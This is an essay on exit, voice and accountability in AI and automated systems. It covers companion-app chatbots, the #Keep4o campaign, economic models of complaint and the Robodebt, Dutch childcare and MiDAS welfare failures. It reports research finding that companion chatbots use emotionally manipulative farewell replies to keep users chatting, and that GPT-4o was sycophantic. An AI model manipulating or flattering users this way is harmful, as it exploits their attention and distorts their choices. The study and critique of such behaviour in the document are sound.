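Some AI companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, used GPT-4o to play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six apps, and ended every conversation with a farewell. Five of the apps replied manipulatively to 37.4% of farewells on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. For example, they said the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called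 Flourish, never did this.

In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly varied the companion's reply to the goodbye and measured how much longer people stayed. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated, on scales up to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

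| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Intention to stop using the app | Intention to criticise it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 48 | 39 |
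| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 42 | 70 | 62 |

Customers would leave or criticise an app that tried to hold them back or begged them to stay when they said goodbye. But a "one more thing" reply kept people in the chat about six times as long as a neutral goodbye, without significantly increasing their intention to leave the app or criticise it. A company that adjusted its app's replies based on cancellations, complaints and time spent would therefore probably end up using the "one more thing" reply.

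Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In another experiment, with 1,160 participants, the hook increased curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. All of that time would count as engagement in the company's usage figures.

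Participants recognised the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but didn't mind it enough to act. An extra 80 seconds is a small harm, and the experiments can't show what happens when an app does this every night for a year.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested again, this time to get GPT-4o back, under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored the model as an option.

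*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* analysed 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Few posts mentioned moving to another service. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

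Many users also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% contained demands about rights or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 52% among posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 such posts.

The posts came from just 381 accounts, and the hashtag attracted people who wanted to keep the model. Users who had switched to a rival had little reason to post, so the study probably understates exit.

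The protesters had serious reasons to object. Some said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. One wished for "a chance to say goodbye", and another called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Even when a company is right to retire a model, doing it overnight can be wrong. The study recommends easing the loss, for instance by offering archives, optional access to old models or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one.

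GPT-4o was also among the models Cheng and colleagues had found sycophantic, and OpenAI had withdrawn an extreme version of it less than four months earlier. Users complained in April that the model was too agreeable, and in August that its replacement was cold. OpenAI gave in within days both times. The strength of a protest shows how much people care about a model, but not whether the model is good for them.

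OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The campaign to save it was still going eight months later, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. A campaigner called BlueBeba was asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, but not its training data or methods, so that supporters could run it themselves. They would then have a real way to leave OpenAI, but the model they ran would still have its faults. Businesses that build GPT-4o into their own software kept their access after February, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will end it in January 2027.

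### Are users the best judges of their own interests?

Supporters of GPT-4o could fairly say that they know their own lives better than researchers do. A lonely person may understand that a chatbot flatters her and still find that it helps her through the evening. Treating her satisfaction as proof that the chatbot has manipulated her would also be unfair, because then no user's satisfaction could ever count as evidence that a system was good.

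However, a person's wants can conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants from practical goals, longer-term commitments and basic values. A woman who has argued with her sister may want to hear tonight that she was right, but also to be on good terms with her sister next year. If an AI system tells her she was right, her thumbs-up reflects only what she wanted tonight. Kanwal and Tran add that using an AI system can change what people want, so their later satisfaction is partly a product of the system they are judging.

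Friends, books and advertising change what people want too, so this can't be enough to overrule users. The theory also leaves open who would decide which influences are acceptable. A more modest approach is to ask people again once they know more. A provider could ask the woman a month later whether the advice about her sister had helped. OpenAI said after the April rollback that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking later should help people who come to regret advice, but it wouldn't help the man who still believes his neighbours are spying on him.

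Users are good judges of faults that they meet often, see clearly and can undo, such as long-winded answers, a cold tone or refusals of harmless requests. Their judgement has much less authority when the harm falls on other people. If a sycophantic model persuades a woman not to apologise to her sister, the sister bears part of the harm but cannot rate the model's response.

Satisfaction is also poor evidence about rare harms. Suppose a health chatbot misses a medical emergency once in every 50,000 conversations, and each user has 500 conversations a year. About 99% of users would go a year without such a failure and could honestly recommend the chatbot. With 10 million users, it would still miss 100,000 emergencies a year.

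When a harm is delayed, users rate the system before they notice the harm. A student may give top marks to an AI tutor that does her homework, then find out in an exam eight months later how little she has learned. By then she may blame herself or the exam. If a harm stays concealed, even a later survey won't help. A shopping assistant might secretly favour sellers who pay its provider, and a customer who overpays by $15 each time could use it happily for years.

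People may recognise an irreversible harm immediately, but leaving or complaining cannot undo it. If a chatbot tells someone to stop taking a necessary medicine and she suffers permanent damage, she can cancel her subscription and complain. Only testing before release could have prevented her injury, though her complaint may protect later patients.

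## When people cannot leave

A claimant who knows that her benefits payment is wrong can't take her claim to another agency, whereas a user who comes to regret a flattering chatbot can cancel it. The claimant belongs to a dependent population, meaning people who need what a system controls and have no acceptable alternative. Someone who could switch to something better, but only with great difficulty or expense, is not dependent in this sense.

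Suppose her correct payment is $900 a month, and that without it she could get $150 a month from relatives. If faulty software cuts the payment by $300, she still receives $600, which is $450 more than if she gave up her claim. If she considered only the money, she would stay through any error smaller than $750. The agency could therefore make very large errors without losing anyone.

### Complaint or silence

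Hirschman expected people to complain more as leaving became harder, because complaining would be the only way left to improve things. He also thought complaints had more force when people could leave, since the organisation then had something to lose by ignoring them. If he was right on both counts, people who cannot leave will complain more, but organisations will have less reason to respond.

People who cannot leave may also say nothing. Suppose an appeal would cost a claimant $120 in lost wages and bus fares, and winning would restore $300 a month for the six months until her next review, or $1,800. If she thinks she has a 10% chance of winning, the appeal is worth $180 to her and she should make it, but at 5% it's worth only $90 and she should stay silent. Dependence makes her need the money more, but it doesn't improve her chances, and it may make her afraid to annoy the people who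 control her income. The Indian borrowers who wanted to thank the instant-loan companies had few other options, and they blamed themselves.

Hirschman's lazy monopoly is an organisation with little competition that is glad to lose the customers who complain most. Suppose a town's public school gets 100 complaints a year, 70 of them from 20 families who could afford a private school. If those families leave, complaints fall to 30 and the officials have less to deal with, but the teaching is no better. Hirschman thought a complete monopoly might sometimes serve people better than one with a little competition, because the customers best able to fight for improvements would have to stay.

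Organisations that use AI could get the same relief from critics without a competitor. A bank could give its richest customers a human adviser and leave everyone else with an automated system. A benefits agency could quickly settle with any claimant who brings a lawyer. The most effective critics would then stop dealing with the faulty software while remaining customers or claimants.

### When a complaint is worth answering

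Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, built a mathematical model to work out which of Hirschman's two effects is stronger. They treat complaining as part of an unwritten bargain, or relational contract, between a customer and a firm. The customer reports a fault instead of leaving, and the firm makes a concession in return. No court can enforce the bargain, because outsiders can't verify that quality fell. The firm will keep its side only if the customer's future business is worth more than the concession.

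The model repeats the same steps in every period, which could be a year:

1. Firms announce their prices, and the customer chooses one firm.
2. With probability *s*, the product turns out worse than she expected.
3. She can complain, which costs her *C* in time and trouble.
4. If she complains, the firm can give her a concession worth *B*.
5. She stays or commits to a different firm.

If this happened only once, the customer would not complain, because she would expect the firm to offer her nothing. The firm would already have her money and would have no future sales to protect.

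When the steps repeat, the firm has future sales to think about. Let *p* be the price, *c* the firm's cost of supplying her, and *δ* the value today of a dollar received next year, which is less than 1. Each future year with her brings the firm *p* − *c*, minus the *sB* it expects to spend on concessions. All those future years together are worth *δ*/(1−*δ*) times that yearly amount. The firm will therefore make the concession if

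*δ*/(1−*δ*) × (*p* − *c* − *sB*) ≥ *B*

Moving the terms with *B* to one side gives

*δ*/(1−*δ*(1−*s*)) × (*p* − *c*) ≥ *B*

The left side is now the largest concession the firm would be willing to make. The customer will complain only if the concession at least covers her trouble, so *B* must be no smaller than *C*. Both sides can keep the bargain if

*δ*/(1−*δ*(1−*s*)) × (*p* − *c*) ≥ *C*

Firms may charge more if they expect to make larger concessions, so *p* here is the price they would charge if the concession were exactly *C*.

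Suppose *δ* is 0.9, *s* is 0.1 and complaining costs the customer $50. The fraction is then 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74. If the firm earns a margin (*p* − *c*) of $20 a year from her, it would give up as much as $94.70 to keep her, which is more than $50, so she can gain by complaining. If the margin is $5, the firm would give up at most $23.70, and she would lose by complaining even if she got all of it.

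More competitors mean lower prices and smaller margins. Gans and colleagues prove that the bargain can hold if the two sides value the future enough and complaining is easy enough, but fails once there are enough firms. With perfect competition, the price would fall until it just covered the cost of supply and the expected concessions. In the example, those concessions come to 0.1 × $50, or $5 a year, which is the margin that was too small for the bargain to hold. So, up to a point, customers have more reason to complain in a concentrated market. One sentence in the working paper mistakenly states the opposite, which contradicts the paper's own proof.

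A pure monopoly can also break the bargain, even though its margins may be very large. A customer can believably threaten to leave one of several similar firms for good, because she loses almost nothing by switching. If she leaves a monopoly, she has to do without the product, and if she needs it, she will come "crawling back", in Gans and colleagues' phrase. The monopoly can therefore safely refuse her a concession, so she has no reason to complain.

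### A test on airlines

The researchers tested their prediction on US airlines. The mix of airlines differs by city and punctuality varies by day, so they could compare reactions to a bad day in cities where an airline had many rivals and in cities where it had few. *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021), the journal version of the study, reports results from about 4 million tweets to or about the airlines. People tweeted more when flights were late or cancelled, and the increase was larger for airlines that ran a large share of a city's flights.

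The working paper reports effect sizes from an earlier version of the analysis, which covered seven airlines from August 2012 to July 2014. For an airline with less than 15% of a city's flights, an increase of one standard deviation in delays and cancellations was associated with an increase of 0.063 standard deviations in tweets. The effect was about 85% larger for airlines with 30–50% of flights and more than twice as large for those with over half. These effects are modest, but the online appendix to *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* shows the same pattern for individual airports and with a different way of scaling the numbers.

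Airlines publicly answered about 21% of tweets. They were more likely to answer people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme or lived in a city the airline dominated. Those customers are probably worth more to the airline, so this also fits the model.

The economist Amalia Miller (2016) discussed the study at a US Federal Trade Commission conference. In *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty*, she asked whether complaining disciplines firms. The study shows what makes people complain, but not whether their complaints made flights more punctual. She also pointed out that some of the tweets may be ordinary customer service requests, since airlines encouraged passengers to use Twitter to rebook cancelled flights. Passengers who tweet to rebook aren't necessarily trying to change how the airline operates.

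Miller's first objection is the more serious one for AI systems. An airline could offer redress, by apologising to every delayed passenger and handing out vouchers, without correcting the delays. Gans and colleagues accept that they couldn't observe customers leaving, and leave open whether making complaints easier improves quality.

The study also doesn't cover people like the claimant, who cannot leave. Even an airline with more than half of a city's flights usually has rivals there, and some passengers can drive instead. The results compare strong and weak competition, so they can't show what happens when there is none.

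### Does power depend on being able to leave?

Political scientists have asked a similar question about citizens and governments. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) try to capture what most political situations have in common. In their model, a government takes something from a citizen, for example by raising a tax or cutting a benefit, and she can leave, object or put up with it. The government gives way only if it needs her more than it needs what it took, and if she would rather leave than accept the loss.

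Suppose a new tax costs a citizen $1,000 and she could avoid it by moving abroad, which would cost her $600. If the government would lose $3,000 if she left, it should drop the tax. But if moving would cost her $1,500, the government knows she will stay and can ignore her objections. Clark and colleagues conclude that voice has no power without the ability to exit. Scott Gehlbach reached the same conclusion in an earlier model.

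Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even governments led by the Social Democrats kept taxes on invested capital low without the family needing to complain, because it could have moved its money abroad.

Mark Warren, a political theorist, also thinks that being able to leave gives people power. He argued in 2011 that citizens with little money, education or time are more likely to stay silent than to speak up when they have no alternative. He wants to give poorer people the power to leave too, by paying for their exit. For example, a parent might get a voucher to spend at any school, so that schools would have to attract her.

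The political scientist Leonard Schoppa disagrees with all of them in *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), a reflection on the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book. He accepts that people have power when leaving is easy, but argues that they also gain power when leaving is impossible, because they are then more likely to organise. In his view, governments respond least when leaving is possible but difficult.

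His main example comes from the political scientist Luis Medina. A dictator wonders whether he can raise water charges fivefold. Nobody can do without water or buy it elsewhere, so the increase hurts everyone at once. A few people protest, others see they aren't alone, and the protest spreads. Social ties help a protest grow, and people form more ties in places where they tend to stay.

Schoppa also argues that protesters can succeed without being able to bring down the government. A ruler who doesn't know how much people will bear can raise the charge in stages and retreat at the first sign of trouble. Schoppa cites research on agricultural societies that found rulers were more likely to set up councils where they could not easily judge how much tax farmers could afford. Those rulers wanted to hear from the farmers because ruining them would reduce future revenue.

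Clark and colleagues' model leaves this out because it assumes that the government already knows everything relevant and that groups are already organised. Schoppa's objection is fair, but he supports his own view with examples and hand-drawn curves rather than measurements. He calls for experiments and observational studies to test it.

His prediction is almost the reverse of the one from the airline model:

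| Account | Leaving is easy | Leaving is harder | Leaving is impossible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gans and colleagues | Few complaints, because margins are thin | Most complaints | Few complaints, because threats to leave are empty |
| Clark and colleagues | The government gives way if it needs the person | The government ignores her once leaving costs more than she lost | The government ignores her |
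| Schoppa | The government responds | The government responds least | People organise and the government responds |

The comparison is rough, because Gans and colleagues vary the number of firms and the other two vary the cost of leaving. But the accounts disagree mainly because they describe different kinds of pressure. Gans and colleagues consider one customer whose business a firm wants to keep. Schoppa considers a crowd that a government fears or needs to understand. A person backed by neither kind of pressure would do badly under every account.

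### The benefits claimant

In the airline model, the claimant is in a worse position than a monopoly's customer, because the customer brings in money. If the agency pays her $900 a month and she pays it nothing, it loses $10,800 a year on her, before administrative costs. An agency that cares only about its budget has no reason to make concessions to keep her.

When the margin is negative, the condition fails however cheap complaining becomes. By contrast, if an AI tool cut the cost of complaining from $50 to $10, complaining to a firm with a margin of $5 would become worthwhile, since the firm would give up as much as $23.70 to keep the customer. The claimant may still win an appeal, but because the law or a conscientious official is on her side, not because the agency wants to keep her.

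She also fails Clark and colleagues' test because, even if she could easily leave, the agency has no financial need for her to stay. The ability to leave gives people power only if their departure hurts someone who can fix the problem. The Wallenbergs' departure would have taken money out of Sweden, but the agency would keep more money if she left.

The government as a whole may save less. If she loses her home over the missing $300 a month, a public shelter might spend $2,000 a month to house her. But if another department pays for the shelter, the agency still saves the $300.

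Many officials want to pay people correctly, and ministers may lose votes over a scandal. But the claimant then depends on the agency's goodwill, and she can do little if it runs out.

Schoppa's argument gives her more hope, because neither she nor the other claimants can leave. However, his examples involve an obvious loss that affects everyone at once. People often learn of software errors in separate letters, sent in different months and for different amounts.

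Suppose a benefits system has 200,000 claimants. If the agency openly cuts every payment by 5%, every claimant who talks to another will find someone with the same grievance. If faulty software instead wrongly cuts the payments of 1% of claimants, 2,000 people lose money. If each of them knows ten other claimants and the errors fall at random, each has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of knowing someone with the same problem, so about 90% of them would ask around and find nobody.

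Errors sometimes cluster. If the software mishandles back pay, everyone at a factory that settled a pay dispute might get a wrong letter in the same month, and they could easily compare letters. The British students who defeated the A-level grading algorithm had similar advantages. They couldn't get their grades anywhere else, all received them on the same day, and already knew one another from school. Their case fits Schoppa's argument well, but a benefits system that makes scattered errors has few of these features.

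Schoppa's second mechanism, information, might work with fewer people. A government that wanted to avoid unrest could investigate the first few dozen complaints without waiting for a protest. But scattered errors don't threaten to cause unrest, so the government has less reason to investigate them. I expect people who cannot leave to organise and complain when a system visibly harms many of them at once, and mostly to stay silent when it harms them separately.

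### The same faulty model in three places

Suppose an airline, a bank and a benefits office all use the same AI model to read documents. Each year it misreads a date for one person in ten and wrongly classifies a document as late. The table applies the airline model to each organisation, with *δ* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1, as before. The margins are invented.

| Organisation | What the error does | Yearly margin on the person | Most it would give up to keep her |
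| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | Refuses a refund | $20 | $94.70 |
| Bank, profitable customer | Rejects a claim about a fraudulent charge | $30 | $142.10 |
| Bank, customer with a small balance | Rejects a claim about a fraudulent charge | $2 | $9.50 |
| Benefits office | Stops a payment | −$10,800 | Nothing |

If complaining costs $50, the airline passenger and the profitable bank customer can expect to get back more than they spend. The claimant and the bank customer with a small balance can't, although that customer is as free to change banks as the profitable one. These conclusions are all inferences. Only the airline row resembles anything that Gans and colleagues tested, and they studied late flights, not AI.

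The claimant has no power over the system but might still benefit from the passengers' complaints. If enough passengers object, the airline may press the provider to fix how the model reads dates, and the provider may send the repaired version to all its customers. This could help the claimant only if the fault was in the shared model and the benefits office installed the repair. It would not help if the office had set the wrong deadline itself.

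The airline might also switch to another provider. Its old provider would then lose the customer most likely to insist on a repair, and the benefits office would still have the faulty model. The Nigerian railway lost its most demanding shippers in much the same way.

### Paying agencies to keep claimants

Warren's proposal suggests a more direct solution. Suppose two agencies administer the same benefit, claimants can choose between them, and the government pays each agency $300 a year per claimant. Serving a claimant costs $280. The benefit itself comes from a separate fund, so neither agency gains by withholding it. Like the airline passenger, a claimant now brings a margin of $20, and an agency that ignores her complaint risks losing that margin.

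If the government also rewarded agencies for low spending, they could again profit from driving people away. Agencies might also avoid claimants with complicated cases, who cost more than $300 to serve. Competition would do little to prevent overpayments, since few people would leave an agency for paying them too much, even if it later demanded the money back.

Schoppa doubts that vouchers would make public services respond. He points out that no health provider depends much on one subscriber, and that most people have only a few hospitals or schools within reach. Limited choice could also weaken collective action, because people who might have organised would move instead. If claimants could choose between two benefits agencies, the most confident might move to the better one, leaving the others with fewer allies. If both agencies rented the same software, even the claimants who moved wouldn't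 benefit.

### Whether people who stay have consented

The claimant's continued use of the system is almost no evidence that she consents to how it works, though an organisation might argue otherwise. She stays because she needs $600 a month, and she would stay whether she approved of the software, hated it or had never heard of it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) gives reasons to doubt the argument even for social media platforms and chatbots, where it looks stronger because people can usually stop using them. The paper describes how computational systems, from search engines and messaging apps to the software that monitors warehouse workers, now shape almost all our relations with other people. A person who leaves one of these systems will usually depend on another to find work, talk to friends or buy things, so she may still be subject to this kind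 of power even if she can leave any particular service.

Lazar argues that such power can be legitimate, but only if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. Consent might help to establish authority, but it wouldn't make a bad procedure fair. A platform that bans people without giving reasons would still owe them an explanation, even if they could easily have left.

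## Welfare automation: where the warnings stopped

Welfare systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan demanded money from thousands of people who didn't owe it and couldn't take their claims to another agency. In all three places, someone worked out what was wrong before the practice stopped. Only the Dutch system relied much on a learned model, and that model only chose whom to check. People set the debts by applying a rule. The cases are therefore poor evidence about the mistakes AI makes, but much better evidence about what happens to warnings, since warnings about a learned model's mistakes would have to pass through the same offices.

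### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It began in 2015 and covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. Its central method was income averaging, a fixed calculation that software applied automatically, and the scheme involved no learned model.

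People on benefits reported their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figure covered the whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported. If the average was higher, the agency asked them for evidence that they hadn't under-reported (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). If they couldn't supply it, the agency demanded money back.

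Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the software calculates that she earned $1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits without reporting it. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the agency will calculate an overpayment of $425 a fortnight and demand $5,525 from her, although she owes nothing.

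The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the year. Many people on benefits don't, because they move in and out of work or have irregular hours. To disprove the debt, the woman might need payslips from an employer that closed years ago.

The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from the government that set up the commission, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims. The higher figure may include people who received a demand but never paid.

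### Warnings before and after the launch

The first warning came before the scheme existed. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, had legal advice that using averaged income to calculate benefits might not be consistent with the law. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, it raised the need for a change in the law throughout January and February 2015 with the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments and designed the scheme.

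That March, a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The Royal Commission later referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. One of the two was Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, who had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the proposal was being prepared.

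By the end of 2016 the scheme was facing heavy public criticism, including suggestions that averaging was unlawful. Human Services paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry. The inquiry was probably the best early chance to stop the scheme, because the Ombudsman was independent and was asking about the right thing.

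Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services and the second person the National Anti-Corruption Commission found corrupt, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission found that she didn't mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff. They later received it with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal, and without the lawyers' original instructions, which would have shown that the explanation was false. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it resumed. Officials could now answer critics by pointing to an independent investigation.

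The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

### Losing cases and keeping the method

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of both departments. Terry Carney, who worked there for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the government couldn't legally enforce the debts. According to the Goulburn Post, he found that recipients weren't responsible for supplying payslips and that averaging wasn't strong enough evidence of a debt. His rulings contained enough information for an engineer or policy official to understand the fault.

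But a ruling at the tribunal's first tier settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal didn't publish it. If Human Services had appealed, the case would have gone to the second tier and become public, but the department didn't appeal Carney's 2017 decisions. As quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", and it went on averaging other people's incomes. The Commission added that not appealing shielded Social Services from bad publicity, since the public couldn't see what the tribunal was deciding or how often.

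A hypothetical example shows why an agency might accept losing appeals. Suppose it raises 100,000 debts of $2,000 each, totaling $200 million, and 2% of people appeal. If all 2,000 win, the agency gives up $4 million and can still pursue the other $196 million. A public ruling against the method would put the whole $200 million at risk. An agency that cared only about money would therefore let the 2,000 people win to avoid a public ruling.

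Human Services neither appealed the tribunal's rulings against it nor changed its method. No one could reasonably expect a department to rewrite its policy after every loss, because the tribunal made about 13,000 decisions a year and different members could reach different conclusions. But a department can appeal a ruling it thinks is wrong, or change its method if it thinks the ruling is right.

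Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that she hadn't read a key ruling. She said a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions. That is about 33 per person a year, though the staff had other work. She also hadn't read the 2014 legal advice. One of her colleagues saw the danger and wrote in an email that failing to appeal a decision that reduced a debt to zero would "open up Pandora's box".

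The department also avoided a Federal Court ruling. Emails shown in InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reveal that it recalculated one woman's debt from her actual income rather than let her test case go ahead. Craig Storen, a former general manager at Human Services, told the Royal Commission that the department still considered averaging valid at the time. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, asked why it hadn't defended that view in court if it was so confident.

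Robodebt continued for eight months after the department received legal advice in that case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging broke social security law. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged tax data without other evidence, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. This was about five years after the first legal advice. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful later that month. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to cancel all debts based on averaging.

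The government as a whole knew about the problem and continued the scheme, although some people in it didn't know. Social Services had written advice about the problem before the first letter went out, and some officials worked to keep that advice from the people who could have stopped the scheme. Cabinet ministers had received a proposal that hid the problem. An appeals branch didn't read important rulings, which at least made it easier not to know.

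### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checks whether they were entitled to it. For years, if parents couldn't prove that they had paid all of their own share, it made them repay the whole year's benefit.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and she pays €2,000. She has proof of paying only €1,500 of her share. If the authority reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing €500, she would have to repay about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €10,000.

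This was a human reading of the law, and applying it required no algorithm. But the authority also used a learned model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the model used lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials who checked these cases didn't learn why the model had picked them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

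Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to several hundred families who used one in Eindhoven. It is unclear how much of the scandal began with the model and how much with these group investigations. The model affected who came under suspicion, and under the all-or-nothing rule a missing receipt could then lead to a debt of tens of thousands of euros over several years. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

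A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began contesting the Eindhoven cases in 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in these cases and should compensate the parents. That August the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the families, calling the authority's approach disproportionately harsh and recommending compensation.

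Unlike the Australians who won at the tribunal, many Dutch parents lost in court. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had accepted the all-or-nothing rule, so the authority could say judges agreed with it. The court changed its position in October 2019, about five years after the first Eindhoven objections and 31 months after Palmen's memo. By then, journalists and a few members of parliament had been pressing the government for answers for some time.

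In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* (*Unprecedented Injustice*), which blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. Many officials may have believed that the law required them to be harsh. That defence is much weaker for the Eindhoven cases after March 2017, because by then the authority's own lawyer had told it otherwise. From then on, the authority knew of serious wrongdoing and failed to put it right.

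### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made almost the same arithmetic mistake as Robodebt. Its software, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), went live in October 2013. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong.

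One cause was that the agency averaged wages over each 13-week quarter. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, then loses his job and claims unemployment benefits for the other seven. His employer reports wages of $7,800 for the quarter, an average of $600 a week. He appears to have earned $600 in each week that he claimed to be out of work.

The system sent people questions about such discrepancies and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Many of the questions went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. Michigan law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the man had received $300 a week for seven weeks, he could owe $2,100 in benefits and $8,400 in penalties, even though no staff member had looked at his case.

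A later review allows a rough estimate of how much averaging mattered. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had checked 14,454 of a group of 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. Averaging was behind 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases. Some of these people may have been working while they claimed benefits, because the agency reversed such cases when the employer didn't supply weekly figures, which happened often. But an accusation of fraud should require those figures from the start.

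The two error rates come from different sets of cases, so neither can safely be applied to all 53,633. People who have studied MiDAS usually estimate that it wrongly accused around 40,000 people. The system included commercial fraud-detection software, but the documented errors came mainly from fixed rules and from the decision to let it issue findings without human review.

Some of the first warnings came from claimants who appealed and from their lawyers. In April 2015, after the system had been running for 18 months, a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued the agency in federal court. The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings that August, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging.

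An agency can switch off one harmful function within months but still need years to repair the harm and most of a decade to replace the system that contained it. Two years after the automatic findings ended, the agency announced that it was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It also kept the underlying software. The agency began work with the consulting firm Deloitte in 2022 on a replacement costing $78 million, according to a letter from its director (Dale, 2023).

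Of the three, Michigan can most plausibly say it didn't know, at least in the first months. MiDAS was new, and the agency could have mistaken a surge in fraud findings for a sign that it was working. But an agency that accuses tens of thousands of people of fraud should check a sample of the findings, especially if it has taken its own staff out of the process. Michigan's failure to do so is closer to willful ignorance. A check of 200 random cases would have revealed an error rate anywhere near 93% within days.

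### From the claimant to the contractor

A claimant who receives an incorrect letter usually speaks first to a caseworker or a call centre. Some of these staff in Australia understood the fault. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme that she had raised the errors with her superiors, including the head of the department. The commission's report (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and a process for managers to respond to it.

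Dutch caseworkers were in a worse position to notice a pattern, because the model gave them cases without reasons. Michigan automated its findings altogether, which saved caseworkers' wages but removed the people most likely to notice a pattern. A caseworker who reviewed 50 cases a week would soon have seen that many of the "fraudsters" had simply lost their jobs partway through a quarter.

Contractors mostly worked at points where they had little reason to pass warnings back. Australia sent some debts to private collection agencies, which had incentives to mention the government's enforcement powers, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A collector earns nothing by discovering that a debt is false. In Michigan, private companies built and supplied the software. Claimants later sued the companies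 and agency officials, but they had no contract with the companies and no practical way to ask them to fix the software.

The table compares the cases against the six conditions for correction.

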